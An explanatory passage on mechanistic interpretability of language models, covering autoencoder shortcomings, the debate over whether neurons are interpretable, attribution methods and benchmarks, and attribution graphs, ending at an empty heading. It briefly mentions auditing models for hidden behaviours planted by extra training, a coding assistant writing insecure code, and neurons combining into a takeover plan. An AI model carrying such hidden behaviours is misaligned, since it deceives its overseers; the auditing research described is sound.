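In 2024, replacing the real activation at one layer of a language model with an autoencoder's reconstruction made the model's predictions much worse. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, a series of posts on the forum LessWrong, estimated that with the best autoencoders of the time, the model usually predicted only as well as one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. Studying how features in several layers interact requires inserting several autoencoders,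 which could make predictions even worse.

Many papers obscured this by reporting the share of loss recovered. Suppose the model's loss, its average prediction error, is 2.0 normally, 2.2 with the autoencoder and 10 with the whole activation set to zero. The autoencoder then recovers $(10 - 2.2)/(10 - 2.0)$, or 97.5%, even though lowering the loss from 2.2 to 2.0 by training a better model can take an enormous amount of computing power. Leo Gao, another interpretability researcher, agreed in reply that comparing against zero gives misleadingly high scores. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, guessed that autoencoders might be useful anyway, but added that nobody knew how to evaluate them.

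Feature splitting is a separate problem. When Bricken and colleagues trained larger dictionaries on the same model, a feature from a small dictionary often became several narrower ones. One feature for base64, a way of writing computer data as letters and digits, split into three. Neither dictionary is wrong, but the choice between them can change an attribution. An auditor who ignores features that account for less than 0.3 of an effect would report a single feature that accounts for 0.45, but would report nothing if a larger dictionary split that feature into three of 0.15 each.

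Dictionaries also vary between training runs, because training starts from random weights and many different dictionaries can reconstruct the activations about equally well. Astral Codex Ten's *The Story So Far* notes that different teams' feature maps of the same model differ. A feature in one dictionary may therefore reflect the autoencoder as much as the model. A feature's readability is weak evidence that it comes from the model, since Barez and colleagues point out that these methods can find interpretable features even where there is no superposition.

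*Methodological disaster zone*, an annotated song about the quarrel between researchers who favour autoencoders and those who favour causal methods, includes weak results against simple baselines among its complaints. Transcoders, an autoencoder variant that predicts an MLP's output from its input, also leave an error term. These problems made neurons worth reconsidering. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reported that MLP neurons are as sparse a set of units as autoencoder features, which removes one of the main reasons for training a dictionary.

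### Cammarata's case for neurons

In an October 2026 essay, *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Nick Cammarata of the AI company Goodfire argued that he and others had misread the best-known evidence for superposition, and that researchers can study networks without untangling them first.

Cammarata's most famous example is a neuron in InceptionV1, Google's 2014 image-recognition model. The neuron responds to cats' faces and the fronts of cars, and in 2020 Cammarata and his co-authors presented it as a mixture of unrelated concepts. He now describes it as a detector of V shapes. The Hindustan Times reports that it also fires for pool tables but not for a dobermann's face or a snail's shell. These extra cases make the new reading persuasive, because almost any two things share some property if one looks for it afterwards. The reading may still be incomplete. Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability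 Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions* describes a revision of 30 October in which Cammarata clarified that the neuron does detect cats and cars, with the V shape as their common feature.

The retraining experiments are better evidence. Almost none of the neurons in InceptionV1's last layer had been easy to interpret. After ordinary improvements to the architecture, with size and training data unchanged, Cammarata judged 99–100% of them easily interpretable. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. If networks pack unrelated things together when they have too few neurons, the small versions should have had the most arbitrary neurons. Instead, their neurons covered broader concepts, such as one neuron for all cars where a larger version had several for particular kinds. This counts against superposition in InceptionV1, but it may not hold for language models, which have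 far more to represent than image classifiers.

Cammarata proposes that the remaining mixtures arise through recursive generalisation, in which a neuron comes to detect new patterns during training, each related to one it already detects. One neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the end result could easily think the neuron had two unrelated meanings.

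Cammarata's 2023 project at OpenAI found about 1.7% of the 307,200 neurons in the language model GPT-2 XL interpretable. The Hindustan Times reports that he now judges about 70% of a random sample of 500 to have one main meaning. Neurons in Qwen3-32B, a much newer open model, can output positive or negative values, and each sign is called a pole. Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% of these poles have one main function, another 7% have two related functions, and 2–4% are not yet understood.

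### Replies to the essay

Zvi Mowshowitz, on his blog thezvi, pointed out that the 1.7% and 90% figures are not directly comparable. They describe different models and use different standards, and the 90% figure counts each neuron's positive and negative poles separately. A neuron that fires positively for cats and negatively for tax law would count as two clean poles. If 90% of poles are clean, and the two poles of a neuron are independent, only 81% of neurons are clean at both poles.

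GPT-2 XL's weights haven't changed since 2023, so the whole rise from 1.7% to 70% comes from better tools and a different standard of judgement. Sampling error, about 4 percentage points either way for 500 neurons, matters less than the uncertainty over what counts as one meaning. Cammarata concedes that the share depends on how far one looks into weak activations, where a neuron for Donald Trump also responds to people around him. He calls the essay a working hypothesis and the Qwen audit preliminary.

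IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* reports that Nanda found the essay's definition of a single meaning too loose and several of its examples still polysemantic. The Hindustan Times describes his more basic objection, that understanding part of what a neuron does doesn't guarantee a complete picture. A neuron for pointed objects could form part of a plan to take over the world when it fires together with one for socks. This seems right, and it would hold even if the 90% were exact, because a harmful behaviour can come from how clean neurons combine. *Media Monitor* (2026) summarises two blunter reactions. Chris Potts of Stanford University called the essay little more than a hunch, and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that researchers understand less than 0.01% of a leading model's internal workings.

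### Measurements since the essay

Cammarata and his colleagues published a technical follow-up in November. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) studies Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which divides each MLP into many blocks called experts and runs only a few per token. Removing the weakest 92.2% of expert neuron activations in every run raised the loss by 2.9%. Most neurons had a single role or one dominant role, though Tigges and colleagues acknowledge that some are genuinely polysemantic.

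They also had AI agents write a description of each neuron. Given only a description, another model could distinguish passages where the neuron fires from random text with 95% accuracy. That is an easy test, because random text seldom touches on a neuron's topic, so even a vague description would pass. In a harder test, they removed a neuron, which damages the model's predictions, and put back values simulated from its description. This repaired 73% of the damage that such a replacement could repair. That figure applies to strong activations, where the descriptions work best.

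In a LessWrong reply, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, the pseudonymous inneratom-ai (2026) pointed out that Tigges and colleagues had left one expert untouched, the one that runs on every token. When that expert is counted, the model kept about 18% of its active neurons instead of 7.8%. inneratom-ai also tested how many neurons each of 23 open models must keep per token to hold the rise in loss to 2.9%. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share falls from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number rises from about 14,000 to 286,000 because the largest model has 36 times as many neurons. So larger models are sparser, but a full account of one prediction is longer. A single behaviour may need far fewer neurons. However, a 2.9% rise in average loss could hide the complete disappearance of a rare behaviour.

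### What a neuron adds to the output

Most of these judgements start from the inputs that make a neuron fire. That can mislead. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* mentions experiments in which the top examples for random directions formed coherent patterns about as often as those for trained neurons. An alternative is to look at what the neuron contributes. An MLP neuron adds its activation $a_i$ times a fixed vector $w_i$ to the residual stream. If $u$ is the direction that raises the logit of one answer over another, the neuron's direct contribution to that choice is

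$$c_i = a_i\,(w_i \cdot u).$$

CODEC (2026) attributes a network's behaviour to contributions instead of activations. The two can rank neurons differently. A neuron with an activation of 5 and $w_i \cdot u = 0.01$ contributes 0.05, while one with an activation of 0.5 and $w_i \cdot u = 0.8$ contributes 0.4. Ranking by activation would place the first neuron above the second, even though it contributes less.

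Some neurons that appear to mix unrelated concepts look consistent when described by the tokens they promote. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), from a fellowship programme at the AI company Anthropic, describes a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that fires for a question about password-cracking software and for one about who wrote a Gospel. In both cases it promotes the token "John", for the program John the Ripper and for John the evangelist. An automated description of when the neuron fires doesn't mention the name. Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. A neuron could still contribute different concepts on different occasions, so this finding doesn't show that each neuron has one meaning.

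Neurons are attractive to auditors because using them requires no labelled examples or second network. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap selected neurons by what makes them fire and what they contribute, then used them to detect harmful text. The neurons generally did better than keyword search but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They also helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in models that had received extra training. This was possible because each neuron in the altered model has a counterpart in the original, whereas features in two separately trained dictionaries are not matched in this way.

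### Weights as units

Neurons and features describe a network on a given input. Parameter decomposition looks for units that hold across inputs, by splitting the network's weights $W$ into a sum of simpler pieces,

$$W = P_1 + P_2 + \dots + P_n,$$

chosen so that any one input needs only a few of them. If a prompt about cooking needs only $P_3$ and $P_8$, deleting the other pieces should leave the output unchanged. Because the pieces have to add up to the original weights, there is no counterpart to the autoencoder's error term, although some pieces may resist interpretation. The auditor of the coding assistant could delete the piece behind the insecure code and check whether the model still writes good code for everyone else. The difficulty is finding the pieces, since the search has to adjust all of them together and test many combinations on many inputs.

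## Dividing an effect among many parts

Attention heads, neurons and learned features pose the same problem that pieces of the weights do. The effect of removing one can depend on which others remain, as with GPT-2's name mover heads, which have backups. The separate effects therefore may not add up to the total, so listing them doesn't yet divide a behaviour among its causes.

### Two small networks

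Suppose a network has two components, $a$ and $b$, and each has the value 0 on the altered prompt and 1 on the original. The output is either

$$y = ab \qquad \text{or} \qquad y = a + b - ab.$$

The product $ab$ is 1 only when both components are 1, whereas $a + b - ab$ is 1 when at least one of them is. In both networks, the output is 0 on the altered prompt and 1 on the original, so the total effect to divide is 1.

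Suppose components $a$ and $b$ are both 1 in the original run and both 0 in the altered run. If $y = ab$, setting either component to 0 in the original run lowers the output from 1 to 0, so each has an effect of 1 and the two effects add up to twice the total effect. If $y = a + b - ab$, setting either one to 0 changes nothing, so both effects are 0. Restoring one component to 1 in the altered run reverses these results, so both effects are 0 for $ab$ and 1 for $a + b - ab$.

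What these measurements leave out is the interaction between the components. If $e_a$ and $e_b$ are the effects of restoring each one alone, the total effect is

$$e_a + e_b + e_{ab}, \qquad e_{ab} = y(1,1) - y(1,0) - y(0,1) + y(0,0).$$

For $ab$ this comes to $0 + 0 + 1$, and for $a + b - ab$ it comes to $1 + 1 - 1$. Three components can have three pairwise interactions and one three-way interaction. With $n$ components there are $2^n$ combinations of original and replaced values, and the output for any one combination may not be predictable from the others. A complete account therefore needs $2^n$ runs, as *Matryoshka Attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) points out. That is about $2.2 \times 10^{43}$ runs for the 144 heads of GPT-2 small, and 67 million for just the 26 heads of the IOI circuit. Real networks are presumably more regular than this worst case, and every practical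 method relies on that regularity.

The zeros for $a + b - ab$ follow from the idea of causation behind the experiment. According to *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (2024), interpretability researchers mostly take for granted the philosopher David Lewis's counterfactual theory, under which an effect would not have happened without its cause. When two similar causes act at once, neither meets this condition.

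*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) describes circuits as combinations of three kinds of gate: AND gates such as $ab$, OR gates such as $a + b - ab$, and ADDER gates, in which the contributions add. *Navigating by Old Maps* (2026) distinguishes the three kinds by combining removal with restoration, which takes two runs per component. This method can fail for larger groups. If the output is 1 whenever at least two of three components are 1, removing any one changes nothing, and neither does restoring only one, so both tests miss all three components.

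### Shapley values

In 1953 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed a way to divide a group's earnings among its members. To apply it to a network, a researcher switches the components from their altered to their original values one after another, credits each with the change in output at its turn, and averages over all possible orders. If $v(S)$ is the output when only the components in the set $S$ have their original values, component $i$ receives

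$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \not\ni i} \frac{|S|!\,(n - |S| - 1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr].$$

If $y = ab$, the component that comes second gets all the credit, and if $y = a + b - ab$, the component that comes first does. Each component comes first in one of the two orders and second in the other, so each gets an average credit of 0.5 in both networks. The table also includes an ADDER gate and a network that outputs 1 when exactly one component is 1. The table's last column also holds for integrated gradients, a method described below.

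| Network | Total effect | Removing one part | Restoring one part | Shapley values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $ab$ | 1 | 1 and 1 | 0 and 0 | 0.5 and 0.5 |
| $a + b - ab$ | 1 | 0 and 0 | 1 and 1 | 0.5 and 0.5 |
| $(a + b)/2$ | 1 | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 and 0.5 |
| $a + b - 2ab$ | 0 | −1 and −1 | 1 and 1 | 0 and 0 |

Shapley values always add up to the total effect, a property called completeness. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks with a Polynomial Time Algorithm for Shapley Values* (2019) shows that no other method satisfies completeness together with four further requirements. Shapley values also give sensible answers where testing one component at a time fails. For example, when any two of three components suffice, each gets one third. But Shapley values can't distinguish joint causes from redundant ones. They give the same shares for $y = ab$ and $y = a + b - ab$, although switching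 off the behaviour requires removing only one component in the first case and both in the second.

Computing exact Shapley values requires all $2^n$ combinations of the $n$ parts. Sampling takes fewer runs, but 100 random orders of GPT-2 small's heads still take about 14,400. When the method is applied to a network's inputs, each order passes through mixtures of the two inputs. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) raises the concern that these mixtures may be unlike anything the network saw in training, which could distort the result.

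### Gradients

Patching $n$ components one at a time takes $n$ runs, which is too many for a model with millions of neurons. A gradient is the rate at which the output changes as a component changes, and one backward pass through the network computes it for every component at once. Input-times-gradient multiplies this rate by the size of the swap:

$$s_i = (h_i - h'_i)\,\frac{\partial Y}{\partial h_i},$$

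where $h_i$ is the component's value on the original prompt, $h'_i$ its value on the altered one, and $Y$ the output measure. Interpretability researchers also call this attribution patching. It costs one run on each prompt plus the backward pass, however many components there are.

In the two small networks this matches removal exactly, giving 1 and 1 for $ab$ and 0 and 0 for $a + b - ab$. In general it is only an estimate, because it assumes that the rate stays the same over the whole swap. Sundararajan and his co-authors give the example $1 - \text{ReLU}(1 - x)$, which rises until $x = 1$ and then stays flat. Between $x = 0$ and $x = 2$ the output goes from 0 to 1, but the gradient at 2 is zero, so $x$ gets no credit. Attention can also flatten out, because a head that already puts nearly all its weight on one word hardly responds to a small change in its query.

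Sundararajan and colleagues proposed integrated gradients to fix this. The method averages the gradient along the straight line from a baseline $x'$, here the altered values, to the original values $x$:

$$\text{IG}_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\bigl(x' + t(x - x')\bigr)}{\partial x_i}\,dt.$$

At each point on the line, the sum of the gradients multiplied by their swaps is the rate at which $F$ changes. Integrating that rate gives the total change in $F$, so integrated gradients are also complete. If $y = ab$, the gradient for $a$ at point $t$ is $b = t$, which averages 0.5. If $y = a + b - ab$, the gradient is $1 - t$, which also averages 0.5.

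Integrated gradients don't always agree with Shapley values. When the inputs to $\min(x_1, x_2)$ move in a straight line from the baseline $(0, 0)$ to $(1, 3)$, $x_1$ is always the smaller one after the start, so integrated gradients give it all the credit. Shapley values give each input half. Sundararajan and colleagues call the choice between these answers somewhat subjective. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) explains that both methods come from the economics of cost sharing. A method that divides costs fairly doesn't necessarily answer a causal question.

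In practice, the integral is approximated by an average over $m$ points, so the shares no longer sum exactly to the total effect. *A Polynomial Architecture-Attribution Co-Design Framework for Exact Aumann-Shapley Attribution in GNNs* (2026) proves that the gap equals the numerical integration error. With five evenly spaced points, the last at the original values, the components of $ab$ get 0.6 each and those of $a + b - ab$ get 0.4 each, so the totals are 1.2 and 0.8 instead of 1. With 100 points, the totals are 1.01 and 0.99. Sundararajan and colleagues use 20 to 300 gradient computations per input, whereas some applications to language models use only five.

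### Learned masks

Learning a mask tests many components together. Each component gets a number $\alpha_i$ between 0 and 1, and the model runs with the blended value

$$h^*_i = \alpha_i h_i + (1 - \alpha_i)\,h'_i,$$

where $h_i$ is what the component computes from the blended values before it. Training then adjusts all the $\alpha_i$ at once to minimise

$$L(\alpha) + \lambda \sum_i \alpha_i.$$

Here $L$ measures how much of the behaviour the blending destroys, and $\lambda$ is the price of keeping a component.

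Unlike a balanced account, a mask distinguishes the two small networks. Take $L = 1 - y$ and $\lambda = 0.1$. If $y = ab$, the best mask keeps both components, with a penalty of 0.2. If $y = a + b - ab$, it keeps one, with a penalty of 0.1, and arbitrarily drops the other. The dropped component then looks irrelevant, although it could produce the full output on its own.

The smallest set of components that preserves a behaviour can therefore be the wrong set to remove when trying to end it. According to *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, ending the behaviour requires removing only one connection from each AND gate but every connection from each OR gate.

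The masks that Arora and colleagues trained for comparison took 3,000 steps or more, each with a forward and a backward pass. Researchers also have to tune $\lambda$ and train a separate mask for each circuit size.

### An impossibility result

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, studied whether attributions reveal how a model responds when one input changes near its actual value. A loan applicant might want to know, for example, whether a higher income would raise their score. The theorem covers every method that is complete and linear. Linear means that if the model is a sum of separate functions, one per input, each input gets the attribution that the method would give its own function alone. Integrated gradients qualify, and so does SHAP, a popular method based on Shapley values. For any test that relies only on such attributions,

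$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}.$$

Sensitivity is the worst-case probability of detecting the behaviour in a model that has it, and specificity is the worst-case probability of reporting its absence in a model that lacks it. A coin flip scores 0.5 on both, so in the worst case these attributions are no better than guessing.

A model with a single input shows why. Suppose the applicant's income is 1 and the baseline income is 0. In one model, the score equals the income. In another, the score rises from 0 to 1.2 at an income of 0.8, then falls, passing 1.0 at the applicant's income. A complete method gives income an attribution of 1 in both models, but a slightly higher income would raise the applicant's score in the first and lower it in the second. In general, a flexible enough model can have any shape near the applicant and still produce any given attribution by changing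 shape elsewhere between the applicant and the baseline.

An attribution of zero can also mislead. In the last row of the table above, both components get 0 even though removing either changes the output from 0 to 1. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of cancer trials in which researchers took Shapley values near zero to mean that an eligibility rule had no effect on patients' survival.

They also trained small networks on five tabular datasets and three image datasets. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to random guessing in almost every test. Plain gradients and other local methods did much better on some of the tabular datasets, but no method clearly beat guessing on the images.

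The theorem doesn't apply to linear models, on which all these methods give the right answer, or to methods that optimise the task of interest directly. Plain gradients are reliable for small enough changes. Running the model many times also works. For a model with ten inputs whose output never changes faster than its input, Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that about 20,000 runs would detect over 90% of cases where a 5% change in an input moves the output by more than 1%, with no false alarms.

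The proof covers inputs that can take a range of values, so it doesn't directly apply to a component that is either left unchanged or replaced. The two small networks show that completeness isn't enough in that case either. Measuring how well integrated gradients work on trained language models takes experiments, because a worst-case result can't establish it.

### A benchmark for circuits

*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) introduced the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark to compare methods on the same tasks. Its circuit track has four tasks: indirect object identification, addition and subtraction of numbers with up to two digits, multiple-choice questions about the colour of an object named in the prompt, and school science questions. The models are GPT-2 small, Qwen-2.5 0.5B, Gemma-2 2B and Llama-3.1 8B, all from 2024 or earlier and far smaller than current systems. Not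 every model can do every task, so the track covers 12 of the 16 possible pairings of model and task.

Each method ranks a model's components, or the connections between them, by importance. The evaluation keeps the top share $k$, replaces everything else with values from an altered prompt, and measures the logit difference $m$. The faithfulness of the resulting circuit $C$ is on the same scale as the recovery score for a single patched head:

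$$f(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(N) - m(\varnothing)},$$

where $N$ is the full model and $\varnothing$ the model with everything replaced. Repeating this at ten sizes, from 0.1% to 100% of the connections, produces a curve, which the benchmark summarises in two ways:

$$\text{CPR} = \int_0^1 f(C_k)\,dk, \qquad \text{CMD} = \int_0^1 |1 - f(C_k)|\,dk.$$

The circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under the curve. Higher is better, so CPR rewards finding components that promote the right answer. The circuit-model distance (CMD) is the area between the curve and 1. The best possible CMD is zero, so to score well a circuit must also include the components that work against the right answer.

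In tests by Mueller and colleagues, integrated gradients did best on average, with only five steps. On indirect object identification in Qwen, one version reached a CMD of 0.02, compared with 0.72 for random rankings. Patching every connection separately did worse, at 0.49, even though it measures each effect exactly and gradients only estimate it. Mueller and colleagues offer two possible reasons. Exact patching is so slow that they ran it on fewer examples, and the effects of removing single connections may not predict the effect of removing many together. The second reason can't fully explain the result, because a mask-learning method that considers many connections at once didn't come first either.

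They also trained a model to contain a known circuit and checked the rankings against it. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the best version of integrated gradients scored 0.81 and exact patching scored 0.28.

*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) describes a later competition on the benchmark, in which entrants did well by combining several methods and by filtering out components with unstable effects. All these scores depend on how the benchmark defines faithfulness. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) tried small, seemingly reasonable changes to how researchers measure faithfulness on three known circuits, including the one for indirect object identification, and often got significantly different scores.

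### Matryoshka Attribution

In September 2026, Arora and colleagues at Stanford University published a form of mask learning that produces one ranking for all circuit sizes. It works as follows:

1. Give every component a score $s_i$ of 0.
2. Pick a pair of prompts and a random budget $k$, the number of components to keep, between 1 and $n - 1$.
3. Turn the scores into a mask, $\alpha_i = \sigma(s_i + c)$, where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1 + e^{-z})$ and $c$ is the number that makes the mask values add up to $k$.
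4. Run the model on the original prompt, blending each component with its value from the altered prompt according to the mask.
5. Measure how strongly the output still favours the original answer, adjust the scores along the gradient to strengthen it, and return to step 2.

The standard setting repeats this 500 times for heads and MLPs and 5,000 times for connections. Suppose three components have scores of 2, 0 and −2. With a budget of 1 the mask values are 0.71, 0.25 and 0.04, and with a budget of 2 they are 0.96, 0.75 and 0.29. Every value grows with the budget, so smaller circuits nest inside larger ones. The budget also replaces the penalty $\lambda$, which then doesn't need tuning.

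Forcing circuits to nest could in principle exclude the best circuit at some sizes, but it seems to do little harm. Arora and colleagues used two older methods to train separate masks for different sizes. On average, 97% of the components in a smaller mask were also in the larger one for one method, and 90% for the other. The separate masks needed about 50 times as much training as the nested circuits and still did worse.

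With the simplest training rule, the first update gives each component, on average, its integrated gradient minus the mean over all components. The integrated gradient here weights the middle of the line most. Later updates compute gradients while other components are partly replaced, so the scores come to depend on joint effects. The two small networks each have two components, so the budget is always 1 and the mask values are $\alpha$ and $1 - \alpha$. If $y = ab$, the output, $\alpha(1 - \alpha)$, is largest at $\alpha = 0.5$, so the components tie. If $y = a + b - ab$, the output, $1 - \alpha(1 - \alpha)$, is smallest at $\alpha = 0.5$, so even the slightest imbalance moves one component to the top of the ranking and the other to the bottom. The method separates joint from redundant causes here, but in a larger network a redundant component near the bottom would look just like an irrelevant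 one.

Arora and colleagues argue that the theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues doesn't apply to their method. Adding 10 to every score leaves every mask unchanged, so the sum of the scores has no meaning and the method isn't complete. It isn't linear either, because a component scored by itself stays at 0. They put more emphasis on the method optimising the chosen task directly, as Bilodeau and colleagues recommended. Being exempt from the theorem doesn't show that the method is accurate, though. And because the sum of the scores has no meaning, the scores don't divide the effect into shares, and only their ranking matters.

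The same procedure can blend two versions of a model's weights to find which fine-tuning changes are responsible for a behaviour.

### What the leaderboard score rewards

Arora and colleagues report that their method averaged 5.6 on the benchmark's official leaderboard, compared with 1.95 for the runner-up. On the public test set, it also beat every baseline they tested by a statistically significant margin.

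The leaderboard score is a CPR, and circuits that matched the full model at every size would score about 1. A score of 5.6 means that the circuits favour the right answer far more strongly than the full model does. They can do this by leaving out components that oppose that answer, such as GPT-2's negative name movers. The method is evidently very good at finding components that promote an answer. But the same circuits are a poor guide to how strongly the full model favours its answer, because their average CMD would be at least 4.6, while random rankings get about 0.7.

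Arora and colleagues criticise the metric themselves. The logit difference has no upper limit, so very high values at some sizes can hide poor ones at others. Large circuits also dominate the area. The interval from 50% to 100% of the components makes up half of its width. A random ordering recovers almost nothing at 50% and necessarily everything at 100%, so this interval alone earns it

$$0.5 \times \frac{0 + 1}{2} = 0.25.$$

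The circuits a person could hope to understand are those smaller than 1% of the model, and they make up less than 1% of the width.

Their alternative, compactness, measures how often the circuit still scores the original answer above the altered one, giving equal weight to every tenfold increase in circuit size. On this measure, Matryoshka Attribution scores higher than integrated gradients or slightly lower, depending on the units. Sampling small budgets more often during training raises its score above that of integrated gradients but lowers its CPR.

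## Tracing the route from input to output

A ranking of heads or features doesn't show how they connect. In GPT-2 small, the S-inhibition heads and the name movers both matter for indirect object identification. The ranking could be the same whether the S-inhibition heads work through the name movers or act on the logits directly, so a researcher has to test the connection itself.

### Path patching

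Wang and colleagues tested such connections with path patching, which changes what one component receives from another and leaves everything else alone. Because the residual stream is a sum, the input $h_B$ of a later head B includes whatever an earlier head A added. The researcher swaps that one term for what A produced on an altered prompt:

$$h_B^* = h_B - A(x) + A(x').$$

Other components still receive $A(x)$. If the logit difference drops, A affects the answer through B. Wang and colleagues found the S-inhibition heads by making the swap only where the name movers compute their queries.

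GPT-2 small has 9,504 pairs of heads in different layers, so testing them all is feasible. Millions of learned features form far too many pairs to patch one at a time.

### A stand-in for the MLPs

Attribution graphs map the connections among learned features on one prompt without a separate run for each pair of features. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) presents these graphs for a small 18-layer research model and for Claude 3.5 Haiku.

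The MLPs make this difficult. When an earlier feature changes what enters an MLP, the effect on the MLP's output depends on everything else that enters it, because the function $\sigma$ is nonlinear. Ameisen and colleagues therefore trained a cross-layer transcoder, a set of sparse features that imitates the MLPs. At layer $\ell$ it computes

$$a^{\ell} = \text{JumpReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}^{\ell}\,x^{\ell}), \qquad \hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell' \to \ell}\,a^{\ell'},$$

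where $x^{\ell}$ is the residual stream, $a^{\ell}$ holds the feature strengths and $\hat{y}^{\ell}$ approximates the MLP's output. JumpReLU sets values below a threshold to zero and leaves the rest unchanged. As with a sparse autoencoder, training penalises both reconstruction error and the use of many features.

A feature in a cross-layer transcoder reads from one layer but can write to every later one, which shortens the graphs. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", separate transcoders for each layer gave a seven-step path consisting only of Copenhagen features. The cross-layer transcoder reduced these to features in the first layer. The shorter graph is easier to read, but if the real model reinforces "Copenhagen" layer by layer, the graph doesn't show it.

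Substituting the transcoder for the MLPs gives a replacement model. The best replacement for the 18-layer model had 10 million features and predicted the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. These prompts were harder than average because Ameisen and colleagues used only tokens that the original predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence. The transcoder's normalised reconstruction error was about 11.5%, with 88 features active per token. Haiku's transcoder, which had 30 million features, had an error of 21.7%, with 235 active per token.

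A replacement model that gives a different output from the original half the time is a poor basis for explaining a particular output. Ameisen and colleagues therefore correct it for each prompt by adding the transcoder's errors back in as fixed quantities, called error nodes, and freezing the attention weights and normalisation factors at their values from the original run. The resulting local replacement model gives exactly the original output on that prompt. The corrections guarantee this match, so it isn't evidence that the two models work in the same way.

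### Edges, errors and pruning

The nodes of an attribution graph are the prompt's tokens, the active features, the error nodes and the possible next tokens. The edge from feature $s$ to feature $t$ has the weight

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\,w_{s \to t},$$

where $a_s$ is the strength of $s$. The number $w_{s \to t}$ adds up all the direct routes between them, either along the residual stream or through attention heads that copy information between positions. Since everything on these routes is now frozen or linear, a feature's total input is the sum of its incoming edges. Suppose a "Texas" feature receives 3.0 from a "Dallas" feature (strength 2, weight 1.5), 1.4 from a "state" feature, −0.4 from an unrelated feature and 1.0 from error nodes. Its total input is 5.0, and if this is above the threshold, the feature is active at strength 5.0.

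To find out how much each node matters for the output, Ameisen and colleagues take the absolute value of every edge and rescale them so that each node's inputs sum to 1. The influence of one node on another is the sum over all paths between them, each path counting as the product of its edges. If $A$ is now the matrix of rescaled edges, the influences are

$$B = A + A^2 + A^3 + \dots = (I - A)^{-1} - I.$$

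For example, suppose the predicted token's logit gets 70% of its input from one feature and 30% from error nodes, and that feature gets 80% of its input from the prompt's tokens and 20% from error nodes. The tokens then have an influence of $0.7 \times 0.8 = 0.56$ on the logit, and the error nodes have the other 0.44.

The tokens' share, 0.56 here, is the replacement score. The completeness score is more lenient. It is the average share of each node's direct input that doesn't come from error nodes, weighted by the node's influence. In the graph for "Examiner interviews are available via", which the 18-layer model completes with "telephone", completeness was 0.80 and replacement 0.61. So 39% of the influence on the output started at error nodes, which nobody can interpret. With separate transcoders for each layer, completeness was almost the same at 0.78, but replacement fell to 0.37. Longer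 paths explain much of such a gap between the two scores. If a fifth of every node's input is error, a path of two steps keeps 64% of the influence and a path of four steps keeps 41%.

The graph for even a short prompt can have millions of edges. The default pruning keeps the nodes that account for about 80% of the influence on the logits, which typically leaves one in ten nodes and one in 500 edges. After this pruning, the graph for one prompt that asks for an acronym had 55 nodes and a completeness of 0.70. Stricter pruning left 27 nodes and lowered the completeness to 0.58.

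Researchers then sort the remaining features by hand into groups called supernodes. In another acronym prompt, three features responded to the word "Digital" in different contexts, but only the word's first letter mattered for the acronym. Ameisen and colleagues tried to automate the grouping but found no method good enough. They also chose not to measure how much of the behaviour their simplified diagrams explain, because the diagrams leave out features that are necessary but uninteresting. The scores above therefore apply to the underlying graphs and overstate how much a published diagram explains.

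### From Dallas to Austin

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traces how Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The model might identify the state as Texas and then recall its capital. It might also have memorised a link between Dallas and Austin.

In the graph, "Dallas" features activate "Texas" features, while "capital" features activate a group that Lindsey and colleagues call "say a capital", which promotes the names of capitals in general. The "Texas" and "say a capital" groups together activate "say Austin" features, which raise the logit of "Austin". The graph also contains a shortcut from "Dallas" to "Austin" that doesn't go through "Texas".

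To test the graph, Lindsey and colleagues set one group of features at a time to a negative multiple of its normal strength in the original model. Inhibiting the Dallas features weakened the Texas and "say Austin" features but left "say a capital" mostly unchanged, and the model named other state capitals. Inhibiting the "capital" features weakened "say a capital" and "say Austin" but hardly affected the Texas features. When they inhibited "say a capital", the model completed the sentence with something other than a capital.

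The same prompt with "Oakland" instead of "Dallas" gave a matching graph, with California in place of Texas and Sacramento in place of Austin. The researchers then replaced the intermediate step on the Dallas prompt by inhibiting the Texas features and activating the California ones, and Haiku answered "Sacramento". Swaps to places that aren't US states also worked, though some needed a stronger intervention.

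The swap is good evidence that Haiku represents the state and uses it to choose the capital, because a memorised link from Dallas to Austin couldn't have produced "Sacramento". However, it doesn't show how much that link contributes to the normal answer, because the researchers used interventions strong enough to change the output.

### How much the interventions test

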